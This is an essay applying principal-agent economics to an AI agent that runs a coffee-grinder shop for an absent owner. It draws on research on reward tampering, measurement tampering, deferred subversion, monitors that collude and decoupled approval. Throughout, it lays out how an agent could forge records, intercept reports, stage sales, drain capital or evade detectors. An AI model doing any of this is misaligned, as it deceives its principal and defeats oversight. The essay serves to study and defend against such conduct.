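# Outcome signals that AI agents cannot write themselves: cash, market prices, customers and physical results

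## Changing a result and changing its record

Outcome-based evaluation means judging people by what their work produces, without watching them do it. Employers, clients and investors use it when they hand a job to someone who knows more about it than they do. AI agents are software systems that take a goal, choose their own steps and act through accounts, messages and payments. Their owners also need to judge by results, because an agent can do more in an hour than its owner could read through in a week. However, the owner usually sees only evidence of the results, which the agent may have influenced.

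Economists call the person or body who hands over work and judges it the *principal*, and the person or system that does the work the *agent*. *Agency loss* is what the principal loses, compared with what was attainable, because the agent does something other than what the principal wants. Suppose a woman living abroad owns a small online shop for reconditioned coffee grinders, and an AI agent runs it. The agent buys broken grinders, sends them to a repair workshop, sets prices, writes the advertisements, answers customers, pays suppliers and keeps the books. The shop is a tiny *AI-run organization*, meaning one in which AI agents make most of the operating decisions, whoever legally owns it. If the shop could have earned her 5,000 euros in March but earned 3,500 because the agent spent the month on new advertisements while the workshop ran out of spare parts, the agency loss for March is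 1,500 euros. If a postal strike had caused the same shortfall, there would be no agency loss.

The two Marches look alike to the owner, who is abroad. Once a month she decides whether to keep the agent, change its instructions or replace it. She bases this decision on *signals*, meaning anything she can observe that helps her infer the real result, such as the number of orders, the bank balance, the star rating and the agent's own monthly email.

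Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, sets out the standard model of her position. The agent chooses an effort e, which the principal cannot see ("effort" stands for any choice about how to do the job). She sees a payoff x = e + ε, where ε collects whatever the agent does not directly control, such as market conditions or errors of measurement. She would like to reward effort and can only reward x. For the case of two effort levels, high and low, Holmström derives the best pay scheme s(x), and it obeys

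1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)].

Here f_H and f_L are the probability densities of x under high and low effort, u′ is what one more unit of money is worth to the agent, and λ and μ are positive constants. Pay depends on x only through the ratio of the two densities. Suppose a shop gets 300 orders a month in six months out of ten when the agent runs it well, and in two out of ten when the agent runs it badly. Then 300 orders are three times as likely under good management, and the agent deserves some credit. Where the ratio is one, the bracket is zero and pay is flat, because the principal has learned nothing about the agent's effort.

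Little of this depends on wages. An owner who can only keep or stop using a piece of software weighs the evidence in the same way. Holmström came to think that strong financial incentives inside firms often do damage, and that sometimes it is best to have no pay for performance.

### Signals that nobody's work can move

Evidence about an agent has to depend on what the agent does, so "exogenous" (arising from outside), taken literally, is too strong a word for evidence the agent has not interfered with. The agent cannot affect the rainfall in Lisbon, so the grinder shop's owner learns nothing about the agent from it. Forty millimetres of rain are as likely under good management as under bad, so the likelihood ratio is one.

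Holmström's *informativeness principle*, which he and Shavell published separately in 1979, generalizes this point. An additional signal y is valuable if and only if it carries information about the agent's actions that x does not. Holmström illustrates this with burglary insurance. A householder can take precautions against a break-in, but those precautions don't affect how much damage a burglar does once inside. A break-in is therefore evidence about the householder's precautions, and the amount of damage adds no further evidence. So the insurer should make the householder pay a fixed deductible after a break-in and cover the rest of the damage in full.

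At the opposite extreme, the agent keeps the shop's order book, and the owner looks at nothing else. An agent that runs the shop badly can type "300" as easily as one that runs it well. The ratio is therefore one again, and the owner learns no more about the agent's work from the order book than from the rain.

The two signals fail for different reasons, and the difference is easiest to see on a causal diagram, where an arrow from one thing to another means that intervening to change the first would change the second. The basic diagram has an arrow from the agent's action to the real result and another from the result to the signal. Luck also affects both the result and the signal, in ways the agent doesn't control. In the case of the rain, no path of arrows leads from the action to the signal. In the case of the order book, an extra arrow runs directly from the action to the signal, bypassing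 the result.

The owner needs the agent's action to affect the signal, but only through the real result. In symbols, P(signal | result, action) = P(signal | result), which means that once the result is fixed, nothing else the agent does changes the probability of the signal. *Authoring* a signal means changing it without the matching change in the real result. An *anchor*, or outside signal, comes from parties or processes the agent does not control, so the practical way to improve it is to improve the result.

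The formula has a consequence that looks odd at first. Holmström writes the condition under which a second signal is worthless as f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) h(y | x), and it has the same form as the condition for an anchor, with x as the result and y as the signal. A perfect anchor would therefore be useless to an owner who could see the result for herself. She wants one because she cannot. (Holmström's model also allows for a direct signal of effort, y = e + δ with δ as noise, which would be something like a camera over the workbench. That is watching, and the absent owner has given up on watching.)

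*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) draws the same distinction for people scored by an algorithm. In its main example, a software company filters job applicants partly by how much they have contributed to open-source projects, and applicants find out. If contributing makes people better engineers, the extra contributions raise both score and skill, which the paper calls *improvement*. If skill leads people to contribute but contributing teaches them nothing, the extra contributions raise only the score, which is *gaming*. In both cases, the company's past data would show that contributors are good engineers. Miller and colleagues prove that any procedure for designing scores that reliably produce improvement must solve a causal inference problem. For the shop owner, this means that a signal is not an anchor just because it has long moved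 together with her profits. She has to know what causes what, and the old record dates from before anyone had a reason to try to change the signal.

### Reward tampering as a path on a diagram

AI safety researchers encountered this problem in reinforcement learning, which trains software to choose actions that raise a numerical reward. A program computes the reward from sensor data, and a capable system might tamper with the program or the data.

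In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) mark one node of a causal diagram as the agent's decision and another as its utility, the quantity it maximises. They prove for single decisions that an agent can gain from intervening on a third node only if a chain of arrows leads from that node to the utility. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) apply these diagrams to the reward itself. They define an agent as having an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and doing so raises its observed reward, so the thing must lie on a chain of arrows from the decision to the reward. Such a chain doesn't guarantee an incentive, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

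Everitt and colleagues use a small grid as their test case, on which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds. It earns a point for every diamond in a goal area and loses one for every rock. The designers want the path to run from the agent's action to the state of the grid to the reward. The researchers then add two other paths.

In the first variant, which Everitt and colleagues call reward function tampering, two tiles on the grid hold the reward rule. Standing on one flips the value of rocks between minus one and plus one, and standing on the other does the same for diamonds. The rule starts out wrongly rewarding rocks, and is corrected if the agent passes a tile that stands for the user. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both values to plus one and then collects all the rocks and diamonds. In the second variant, RF-input tampering (RF stands for reward function), the rule is fixed,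 but its only input is the agent's view of the four tiles in front of it, and the agent can add fake diamonds to that view. Everitt and colleagues compare these to little pictures taped to a camera lens. The best policy for an agent that maximises observed reward is to cover all four tiles with fake diamonds and then walk to the goal area.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024) makes the same distinction, using the terms reward tampering and measurement tampering. It associates measurement tampering especially with systems that have a body and act on the physical world, and reward tampering with systems that don't, such as coding assistants. The grinder shop doesn't fit this scheme well. Its agent has no body, but the owner relies on the payment feed and the order table as a robot's designers rely on a camera, so both kinds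 of tampering apply.

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues thought that the reinforcement learning agents of the time mostly weren't capable of serious tampering. A later forum post, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic saw reward hacking in training runs. Reward hacking is a broader term than tampering because it includes every unintended way to get a high reward, even ways that don't alter the reward process.

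One remedy that Everitt and colleagues discuss is to make reward learning *uninfluenceable*, a term from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020). The term applies to the standard used to judge results, not to the evidence about them. When a system has to learn its reward function from what its user says or does, the learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine which reward function is right. The agent's actions can then help it find the right function but cannot change which one is right.

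Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever reward the answer implies. Becoming a banker is the easier way to a high reward, at 10 points against 1 for a doctor. If the parents agree, whatever their answer, the process is *uninfluenceable*, because asking either one only reveals a fact. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask, and the process is *riggable*. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the choice of parent doesn't change the odds, so the process is *unriggable*. It is still influenceable, because when the parents happen to disagree, no fact about the world determines which career is right, and the choice of parent decides it.

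The middle case sounds harmless, and Armstrong and colleagues show that it is not. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as White, with a reward for a White win, or as Black, with a reward for a Black win. Before the toss the agent may swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. The odds of each reward stay at one half, so nobody has rigged anything in expectation. But an agent that swaps now earns its reward by losing, which is a good deal easier. (Everitt and colleagues gloss "uninfluenceable" as a process whose expected output does not depend on the agent's actions. Strictly that is the weaker condition. Armstrong and colleagues show that the two coincide, in expectation, when the set of possible environments is large enough.)

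Even an uninfluenceable process leaves the agent with a reason to learn faster, and Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user. Their broader strategy is to design agents that gain nothing by tampering. The owner of the grinder shop cannot do this because she rents her agent and cannot change its objectives. She can still choose which signals she relies on and who has access to them.

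### Four routes around the result

An agent can stand between an outside event and the owner by recording, reporting, causing or interpreting the event. This position is called *mediation*, and each role gives the agent a way to write the outcome signal.

*Writing the record.* An agent that keeps the order book can enter 300 orders when there were 180. Whoever supplies the data can also skew a record without outright forgery. Holmström recalls his first job, as a planner at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom, which had twenty to thirty factories. He was to collect data from them for a large model that would advise headquarters on where to invest. The people at the factories wanted to know which numbers to enter so that their own plans would get the money. The data came slowly, he grew worried about gaming, and he advised the company to give up the project.

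*Controlling the channel.* Somebody else writes an accurate record, but it reaches the owner through the agent. For example, a payment company sends its monthly statement to the shop's mailbox, which the agent manages. The agent forwards the statement in good months and sends a friendly summary instead in bad months. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The owner's judgment can also be part of the channel. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, point out that a person must observe an AI system's behaviour before rating it, so the behaviour can influence the person's judgment. For example, a summary that misses the key points can get a good rating because it sounds credible. They also consider giving the person a second AI system as an adviser.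 The adviser may catch many problems, but the rating still depends on the person's judgment, and the agent now gains by fooling the adviser as well.

An agent can stage the event that gets recorded. Suppose it opens forty customer accounts, buys forty grinders with the shop's marketing budget, has them delivered to the repair workshop and puts them back on sale. The payment company correctly records forty payments, and nobody has tampered with its statement. But a purchase is normally evidence that someone outside the shop wanted a grinder, and these purchases are not. Holmström cites the scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo, where strong bonus incentives led some managers to sell phony accounts. Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which an agent holds a picture up in front of a camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but people would still call this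 tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering by the relation between what the camera shows and the features of the world that matter for the task.

*Choosing the measure.* In this last case the agent reports only true figures, but it chooses which ones the owner sees. In the month of a big discount it reports the number of orders. The next month, when orders collapse, it reports the average value of an order, and by June it has persuaded her that the number of registered customers is what matters. One remedy is for the owner to fix her measure in January and keep to it. This resembles a design principle that Everitt and colleagues take from Schmidhuber, which is to evaluate future situations by the current reward function. The drawback of a fixed measure is that the agent knows all year what to aim at. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, lists secrecy, randomization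 and choosing the metric after the fact among the ways to stop people from manipulating it. These methods make the measure harder to predict, but they help only if the owner, rather than the agent, chooses it.

Adding signals protects against tampering only to the degree that they are *independent*, meaning that one failure or one agent could not corrupt several of them together. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) studies the case in which an AI system manipulates several measurements at once to create an illusion of good results. It introduces four text datasets for testing whether a technique can tell, when every measurement is positive, if the measured outcome really happened, and it reports much room for improvement in these techniques. If an owner gets five reports through a mailbox that the agent manages, they protect against tampering no better than one report,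 because the agent could alter all five.

### Noise, verifiability and validity

A signal that an agent cannot fake may still be imprecise, impossible to verify in court, or a measure of the wrong thing. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, separate these three problems in a small model. The agent divides its effort between two activities, a₁ and a₂. Its true contribution to the firm is y = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + ε, and its measured performance is p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + φ, where ε and φ are noise. An auditor or a court can verify p but not y, so a formal contract has to pay on p. How well p reflects y depends on θ, the angle between the vectors (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂), which is zero when the measure weights the activities in the same proportions as the true value does. If neither side is averse to risk, the best bonus per unit of p is (‖f‖/‖g‖) cos θ, where ‖f‖ and ‖g‖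 are the lengths of the vectors.

Suppose that in the shop a₁ is care in repairing grinders, worth 3 per unit of effort, and a₂ is pushing orders, worth 1, while the measure is an order count that weights them 1 and 3. The cosine between the values and the weights is 0.6 and their lengths are equal, so the best bonus is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfectly aligned measure. The model has no separate term for who writes the record, but one can add a third activity, typing in false orders, which is worth nothing but raises the measure. If the measure weights the two honest activities 3 and 1, in line with their value, and false entries raise it by 3 per unit of effort, the best bonus drops from 1 to 10/19, or about 0.53. So a forgeable measure can do roughly as much harm as a badly chosen one, though the owner can fix it by changing a password instead of choosing another measure.

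**Noise** is error that the agent did not choose. It hurts a principal whose agent dislikes risk, because she has to compensate the agent for an unpredictable income, but in Gibbons and Kaplan's risk-neutral version the size of φ does not affect the bonus. Averaging results over time also reduces noise, so a twelve-month average is steadier than one month's result. Holmström notes that, for results drawn independently from a normal distribution of known variance, the average is all a principal needs to judge average effort. He adds that a very noisy signal still has value as long as it carries some extra information. Averaging does not remove error that the agent writes into the record. If the agent writes the order book, twelve months of entries are no more useful to the owner than one month of them.

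An outcome is verifiable if a third party, such as an auditor or a court, can confirm it. The forty staged purchases are verifiable, since an auditor would find forty receipts and forty deliveries. Now suppose an old friend of the owner, whom the agent has never heard of, mentions on the phone that her grinder broke after a week. No court would consider the remark, but the agent did not author it. The owner can still use such knowledge, because Gibbons and Kaplan show that two parties who deal with each other repeatedly may be able to sustain a bonus on an outcome that no auditor could check.

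Validity is how closely a signal tracks what the principal wants. Manheim, following work in psychological measurement, argues that it requires a causal relationship, not just correlation. In his example, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, so the teacher makes the number of questions part of the grade. The students do ask more questions, so the count is accurate, but some of the questions get in the way of learning.

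A measure can be valid without being safe from the agent's authorship, or safe without being valid. Every month the owner's sister, in another city, orders a grinder under her married name and notes on the kitchen calendar how many days it takes. The agent does not know which customer she is, so it can improve the calendar only by delivering faster to everybody. But an agent judged by the calendar would send every parcel by overnight courier and lose money on most of them. The agent has almost no way to write the calendar, but the calendar is not a valid measure for an owner who wants profit. The line for monthly profit in the agent's own ledger names exactly what she wants, but the agent writes it. Manheim mentions a report on measuring autonomous vehicles which asked that measures be "valid, feasible, reliable, and non-manipulatable", and the report was right to list these as separate requirements.

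### Hard cases

An owner can judge her agent better by comparing her shop's sales with the average of ten similar shops, even though the agent has no influence on the other ten and their average is therefore idle by the definition above, like the rain in Lisbon. Holmström's principle explains this, because a signal can carry information about the agent's action either directly or by carrying information about luck. If coffee goes out of fashion, sales fall at all eleven shops, and an owner who sees the other ten decline will not blame her agent. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* finds it strange that many firms do not index chief executives' bonuses to the performance of their industry, since a rise in the oil price lifts essentially every oil company. The average is not an anchor by itself. It makes another signal more precise, and that signal has to be an anchor in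 its own right. The average is also reliable only while the agent cannot influence it. Holmström warns that comparing agents who work together can harm cooperation or lead to collusion, and an agent that may pick the ten shops is choosing its own measure.

Customers post star ratings on somebody else's platform, but the agent can still influence them. It can ask for reviews only from buyers who wrote a happy email, offer vouchers for five stars, or report hostile reviews as abuse. It can also send a charming apology that persuades a customer with a broken grinder to change two stars to four. The apology improves the result if the owner is measuring customer satisfaction. If she is measuring whether the grinder works, it changes only the signal, because the grinder is still broken. The rating is the same in both cases, so the owner has to say which result she is using it to measure.

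The next two cases also depend on what someone takes the signal to measure. In the first, the shop paid 55 euros for a grinder and the agent sells it for 40. A stranger decided to buy it and paid, so the order is genuine evidence that somebody wants grinders at 40 euros. Someone who takes a rising number of such orders for a rising profit has a validity problem, because the orders track demand rather than earnings. In the second, the agent borrows 10,000 euros from a lender, and the bank balance rises by 10,000. The balance is correct as evidence of cash on hand. As evidence of what the shop has earned, it is a staged event, because the deposit came in without the sale that normally produces one.

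These are largely the same case, and the label depends on how one names the result. Whether an agent can author a signal depends on both the signal and the result it is supposed to reflect, so an owner who renames the result can change a problem's label from "authorable" to "invalid" without solving it. In practice, she needs the purchase costs alongside the orders and the debts alongside the balance, and she needs both from somebody other than the agent.

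### Who holds which access

The definition of an anchor refers to the *practical* way to improve a signal, and what is practical depends on how much effort each way takes. An example from Miller and colleagues, adapted here to the repair shop, shows this. The quality of repairs determines how satisfied customers are, and satisfaction determines the rating, with some luck at each step. The owner judges by the rating alone, and the agent can raise the quality, the rating or both. Suppose first that the effort of manipulating the rating and the effort of improving repairs are independent. Raising the rating by one point through manipulation takes half a unit of effort, and raising both the rating and the quality by one point takes one unit, so the agent manipulates the rating and does not improve the repairs. Now suppose that manipulation alone takes one unit and raising both takes half a unit,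 perhaps because it is easier to ask for a good review from a customer whose grinder works. The agent then does best by raising both, and quality rises by one point even though the owner still judges by the rating alone. An agent can therefore have reason to do honest work even when it could forge the signal, as long as honest work takes less effort.

How hard a signal is to manipulate depends on who has which permissions. Under the heading of non-corruptibility, Manheim asks, "Who has access or ability to change the data or manipulate it?" He asks this about administrators as well as the people they measure. The shop's owner could check its bank balance under three arrangements. In the first, the agent emails her a figure each month, and the balance is no more an anchor than the order book. In the second, she logs in to the bank on her own phone, with credentials the agent has never held.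 The agent can now change neither the record nor the channel through which she reads it, unless it can corrupt the bank's own records. But it can still take out loans in the shop's name, or delay paying suppliers until the second of the month so that the balance looks healthy on the first. In the third, the owner also keeps the right to borrow to herself and checks the balance on days she does not announce. The bank account is the same in all three, but the arrangements differ in how much the agent would have to do to change the number she sees without earning anything.

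Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working as agents become more capable, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. A new agent may therefore be able to change a signal that its predecessor could not, even with the same permissions.

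## Why signals the agent cannot write limit the owner's loss

The owner of the grinder shop never sees her agent at work, and an agent with access to the accounts could keep nearly everything the shop earns. Economists have worked out four conditions under which an owner in her position still loses only part of what she has at stake.

1. At least one signal that reaches her depends on the real result, and the agent cannot move it in any other way.
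2. That signal tracks what she wants closely enough for a good reading to rule out a very bad result.
3. She can act on a bad reading by withholding pay, dismissing the agent or replacing it.
4. The agent cannot keep the readings good by running the business down.

Suppose the owner keeps the agent only if the year's signal is at least k, and a signal of at least k guarantees her a result worth at least g. If the best attainable result is worth v, she loses at most v − g in any year after which she keeps the agent. If the result is worth less than g, she dismisses the agent, so she bears the larger loss only once, provided that its successor does better. If she cannot dismiss the agent, she faces the larger loss every year. A signal that does not depend on the result guarantees no minimum, and one that measures the wrong thing, such as parcels posted, makes g close to zero. If the agent pays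 her by selling her assets, the guarantee lasts only until those assets are gone.

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gives the theory for an owner who pays by results. It proves the informativeness principle and includes a small example of how much a single honest signal can reduce the owner's loss. A repairman chooses how much effort, a, to put into a machine. The machine then runs for a random time, a on average, and earns one unit of money per unit of time. If the owner can see the effort, the best arrangement is a flat wage for a = 1. If she sees only when the machine breaks down, the best she can do is to pay him (x/2 + 1/4)² for a machine that ran for time x, and he then chooses a = 1/2. Holmstrom's measure of their joint welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16. With a flat wage and no signal, the repairman would choose a = 0, and the machine would break at once. Paying by the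 breakdown date gets half of the effort the owner would get if she could see it, and not all of it, because the repairman dislikes risk and she has to shield him from some of his bad luck.

Holmstrom found the best pay scheme by asking whether the agent would gain from working slightly more or slightly less. This method assumes that the agent has a single best response to the scheme, which he admitted was very hard to confirm except in particular problems. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, return to the principle without relying on that method. This matters to an owner because a method that checks only small changes in effort can miss a drastic act, such as the agent emptying the bank account.

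### Paying for reported success

Suppose the shop's owner asks her agent to redesign how the workshop repairs grinders. A successful redesign is worth 100 to her, in any unit of money, but the savings arrive over several years, and she has to decide on a reward now, based on a report. The chance of success is 0.8 if the agent works at it and 0.4 if it slacks, and slacking is worth 10 to the agent. A failed redesign looks successful in the report with probability f.

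If the agent works, the owner hears of a success with probability 0.8 + 0.2f, where f is the probability that a failure is reported as a success. If it slacks, the probability is 0.4 + 0.6f. Working raises the agent's chance of a reward by 0.4(1 − f), so the smallest reward that makes working worthwhile is 10/(0.4(1 − f)). With honest reports (f = 0), that reward is 25. The owner pays it 80% of the time, or 20 on average, and keeps 60 of the expected 80.

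| Chance that a failure passes for a success (f) | Reward needed per reported success | Chance of a reported success | Expected reward | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0.80 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 31.25 | 0.84 | 26.25 | 53.75 |
| 0.4 | 41.67 | 0.88 | 36.67 | 43.33 |
| 0.44 | 45 | 0.89 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 62.50 | 0.92 | 57.50 | 22.50 |
| 0.8 | 125 | 0.96 | 120 | −40 |

She can also offer no reward. The agent then slacks, the redesign works four times in ten, and she keeps 40. So once f reaches 4/9 (about 0.44), rewarding results is no better for her than not rewarding them.

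The reward she would need rises without limit, reaching 250 at f = 0.9 and 2,500 at f = 0.99. Her loss is limited because she can stop offering rewards and keep her 40 rather than pay more than the 100 she would gain. If she could see the agent work and pay it 10 for doing so, she would keep 70, so the unreliable report costs her 30. Holmstrom's model includes a similar limit by confining pay to an interval, since an agent cannot hand over more than its own wealth and a principal cannot pay out more than her own wealth plus the payoff.

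Her loss can exceed 30 if she misjudges f. If she trusts the reports and offers 25 when f is 0.5, the agent slacks and reports a success seven times in ten, and she keeps only 22.5. Outside this example, the most the shop's owner can lose is the cash, the stock, the year's profit and whatever the agent can borrow in her name. If she has signed a personal guarantee for the shop's debts, she can lose her flat too. Every loss of money is bounded by what the loser owns or can come to owe, so a bound in the mathematical sense is no comfort. The four premises imply a limit that is below her whole stake and that she can work out in advance.

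Harris and Raviv (1979) found that an owner gains nothing from monitoring the agent's action when the agent is risk neutral, meaning that it cares only about how much it gets on average. The redesigning agent is risk neutral, but the quality of the report still matters a great deal to its owner because the agent has no money of its own to lose. If it had money, she could sell it the savings from the redesign for a little under 70. It would then work hard for its own sake, and she could ignore its reports. But it would have to pay her even if the redesign failed, and an agent on a monthly rental doesn't have 70, though the company that rents it out might.

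### Stopping the money

An owner can also threaten to end the arrangement instead of offering rewards. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990) showed in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* that investors can ease their incentive problem with a firm's managers by committing to end its funding if it performs poorly. Economists have since built a family of models in which a manager can privately divert cash and an investor sees only what the manager hands over.

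Suppose the shop could pay its owner 100 a year, and she replaces any manager, human or software, that pays her less than 70. She reads no reports and never learns what the shop earned, but she loses at most 30 a year under any manager she keeps. If a manager pays her nothing, she loses 100 that year and then replaces it.

The manager has a reason to pay the owner if its place is worth keeping. Suppose it can pocket whatever it does not hand over, and can take either 100 this year and nothing afterwards, or 30 every year. If it values next year's money at δ times this year's, the steady 30 is worth 30/(1 − δ), which is more than 100 when δ is above 0.7. By the same calculation, the most the owner can demand is 100δ a year. That is 90 from a manager with δ = 0.9 and 20 from one with δ = 0.2, which might be a system that expects a newer model to replace it soon, whatever it does.

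A loss limited to 30 a year can still add up. If the owner discounts future money at 5 per cent a year, losing 30 every year for ever is equivalent to losing 600 today, out of the 2,000 that the shop could have paid.

Luck is a reason to set the threshold below 100. In a footnote, Holmstrom considers a case where the result equals the agent's effort plus a random amount between zero and one. An agent that puts in the agreed effort can never produce a result below that effort, so a severe penalty for anything lower gets the effort in full and never falls on an honest agent. Similarly, if a well-run grinder shop pays out at least 70 even in its worst year, the owner's rule never sacks a good manager. If a postal strike can push a well-run shop down to 60, she will sometimes sack a good manager. A lower threshold would reduce those mistakes but allow a larger yearly loss.

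Other people may benefit from a poor result. Bolton and Scharfstein mainly study a rival who knows that investors will pull out after a poor result and therefore sets out to cause one. A competitor of the grinder shop could sell below cost for six months. The signal would then be a misleading measure of the agent's performance, even though the agent hadn't touched it. In their analysis, the best contract relaxes the threat to pull out somewhat to deter the rival, and accepts somewhat worse behavior from the manager.

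The owner must also be willing to carry out her threat to dismiss the agent. If nobody else can run the shop, she loses more by dismissing the agent than by accepting 60 a year, and an agent that knows this can pay her only 60. Bolton later found elements of the "limited commitment approach" in his work with Scharfstein. That approach studies what people can achieve when they cannot bind themselves to a plan.

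A cash threshold also affects work that cash does not measure. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model that can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) applies this reasoning to AI systems. When an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, a strong incentive on the measurable tasks may draw effort away from the others, and a weaker one may serve the principal better. If the grinder shop's owner also cares about careful repairs, raising the threshold from 70 to 90 may harm the repairs more than the extra cash is worth to her.

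### Paying out of capital

Now suppose the shop holds 350 in cash, spare parts and machines, and the agent earns nothing. It can still pay 70 a year for five years by spending the cash, then selling the parts, then the machines. The owner's rule is never triggered during those five years. When the payment fails to arrive in the sixth year, the shop has no assets left.

A well-run shop would have paid the owner 500 over the five years and still have its 350. She has received 350 and has nothing left in the shop, so she has lost 500, though her rule seemed to limit the loss to 150. If the agent can also borrow 140 in the shop's name, it lasts two more years and leaves her with the debt.

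The owner can fix this by judging the payment together with the change in capital. In the first year the agent pays her 70 but the shop's capital falls by 70, so the total is zero and she can dismiss the agent after twelve months. Someone other than the agent has to count the parts and machines, because otherwise she is relying on a figure the agent writes itself. Some capital can't be counted. Customers who expect a sound repair are worth money to the shop, and an agent that fits cheap burrs can profit from that expectation for a long time.

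The prospect of taking the owner's capital also gives an agent a reason to behave well for a while. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) discusses an AI system that manages its overseers' beliefs about what sort of system it is, to win trust and freedom of action that it uses later. Safety researchers have called this "deferred subversion". Rauba and colleagues think the label is unnecessary because economists already know the problem as adverse selection, in which a principal must choose among agents who know their own type when the principal doesn't. An agent might pay the grinder shop's owner 95 a year for three years, get the authority to sign loans, and take everything in the fourth. The three payments are evidence only about those years, and in the fourth she can lose whatever she has put within the agent's reach.

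### Managing without outside signals

Nothing so far proves that an owner *needs* a signal the agent cannot write. She might be able to limit her loss in several other ways.

The owner could inspect what the agent does. Holmstrom notes that with full observation a principal can use a forcing contract, which penalises any action but the agreed one, so she hardly needs to look at results. She can also check only after a bad outcome, or at random. If a check clearly reveals the agent's action and the penalties can be high enough, an arbitrarily small chance of a check is sufficient. In the redesign example slacking was worth 10, so a check one time in ten needs a penalty of 100 and a check one time in a hundred needs 1,000, but an agent that owns nothing cannot pay either sum.

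Inspection also requires skill. Kolt (2026), in the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, points out that principals often hire agents because they lack the skill to do the job, and so cannot judge the work. He expects AI agents to make this worse, since they work at a speed and scale that no person can follow. Rauba and colleagues add that monitoring stops being practical once it takes longer than the task. The explanations that language models give for their decisions may not match how they reached them, and an AI supervisor can process only a limited amount of text at once. The owner of the grinder shop would also be relying on a log of the agent's actions. If the agent wrote the log, she has the same problem as with the order book. If the bank and the email provider wrote it, the log is an outside signal, but it records actions instead of results.

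The owner could also hire three agents to tell her separately whether the workshop's repairs are sound, and compare their answers. Kolt considers AI agents that monitor other AI agents a promising but perilous direction, since the monitors are open to the same failures as the agents they watch. The comparison is useful only if the three cannot coordinate, which is harder to arrange when they all run on the same underlying model. They also need to check the repairs independently. If she rewards agreement, each of them can safely answer "all fine" without exchanging a message with the others. If all three read the workshop's own log, their agreement doesn't show that the repairs are sound. If one of them opens up returned grinders, its report gives her new evidence, because it is based on something the managing agent does not control.

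*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) also proposes a training method for the case in which an agent can influence every channel of feedback. The method trains agents on approval, which is a supervisor's score of how good an action is, taking its later consequences into account. In ordinary training, the agent is scored on the action it takes, so an action that corrupts the score can raise its own score, and the agent learns to repeat it. With *decoupled approval*, the program draws two actions independently from the agent's current policy. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor scores the other. If the action carried out corrupts the score, the inflated score is credited to the other, unrelated action.

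The supervisor's approval of the scored action k in situation s is δ(s, k), and the agent receives δ(s, k) + c, where c is the corruption. c depends on the situation that the agent's real action brought about, not on k. Since the program chose k independently, c raises the scores of all possible values of k by the same amount on average, so it does not affect the expected change to the policy. The proof depends on that independence, so it requires tampering to affect all queries equally.

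Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor stores the score, and the agent can push the blocks. A standard reinforcement learning agent tampered in 78 per cent of episodes and earned an average return of 1.0, against 14.8 for an agent whose rewards bypassed the blocks. The two decoupled agents tampered in 6 and 12 per cent of episodes and earned 13.7 and 11.9. The agent whose rewards bypassed the blocks also disturbed them in 6 per cent of episodes, probably by accident, since it had nothing to gain. Another agent, trained with a penalty from a tampering detector, learned to move both blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84 per cent of episodes and escaped detection in 46 per cent.

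These good results depend on demanding conditions. Uesato and colleagues believe that their assumption about tampering is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score specifically for queries about the same action. An example would be the shop's agent running an advertising campaign that includes messages to the owner about how well advertising campaigns work. The method also needs accurate approval, which in the experiments came from a network trained with access to the true rewards. An owner who could say beforehand which actions were good for the shop would have much less need to judge by results.

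An agent that wants what its owner wants can still lose the owner's money. Rauba and colleagues accept that hidden information does no harm when an agent's aims fully match the principal's, because the agent then reports truthfully. But the owner needs grounds for believing that the aims match, and the agent writes its own assurances. Good conduct in tests is better evidence, unless the agent can tell when it is being tested. Kolt also observes that the trouble with AI agents is often competence rather than loyalty, as when a customer service agent meets an unfamiliar question and gives false information about the company's policies. A loyal agent that misread the market for coffee grinders would keep losing money while reporting sincerely.

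So an owner does not strictly need signals the agent cannot write to limit her loss. She may manage without them if she knows the trade or if her agent has a long record from elsewhere. But an owner who is abroad and has never repaired a grinder can get a bank statement more easily than any of the substitutes.

### What an AI agent has to lose

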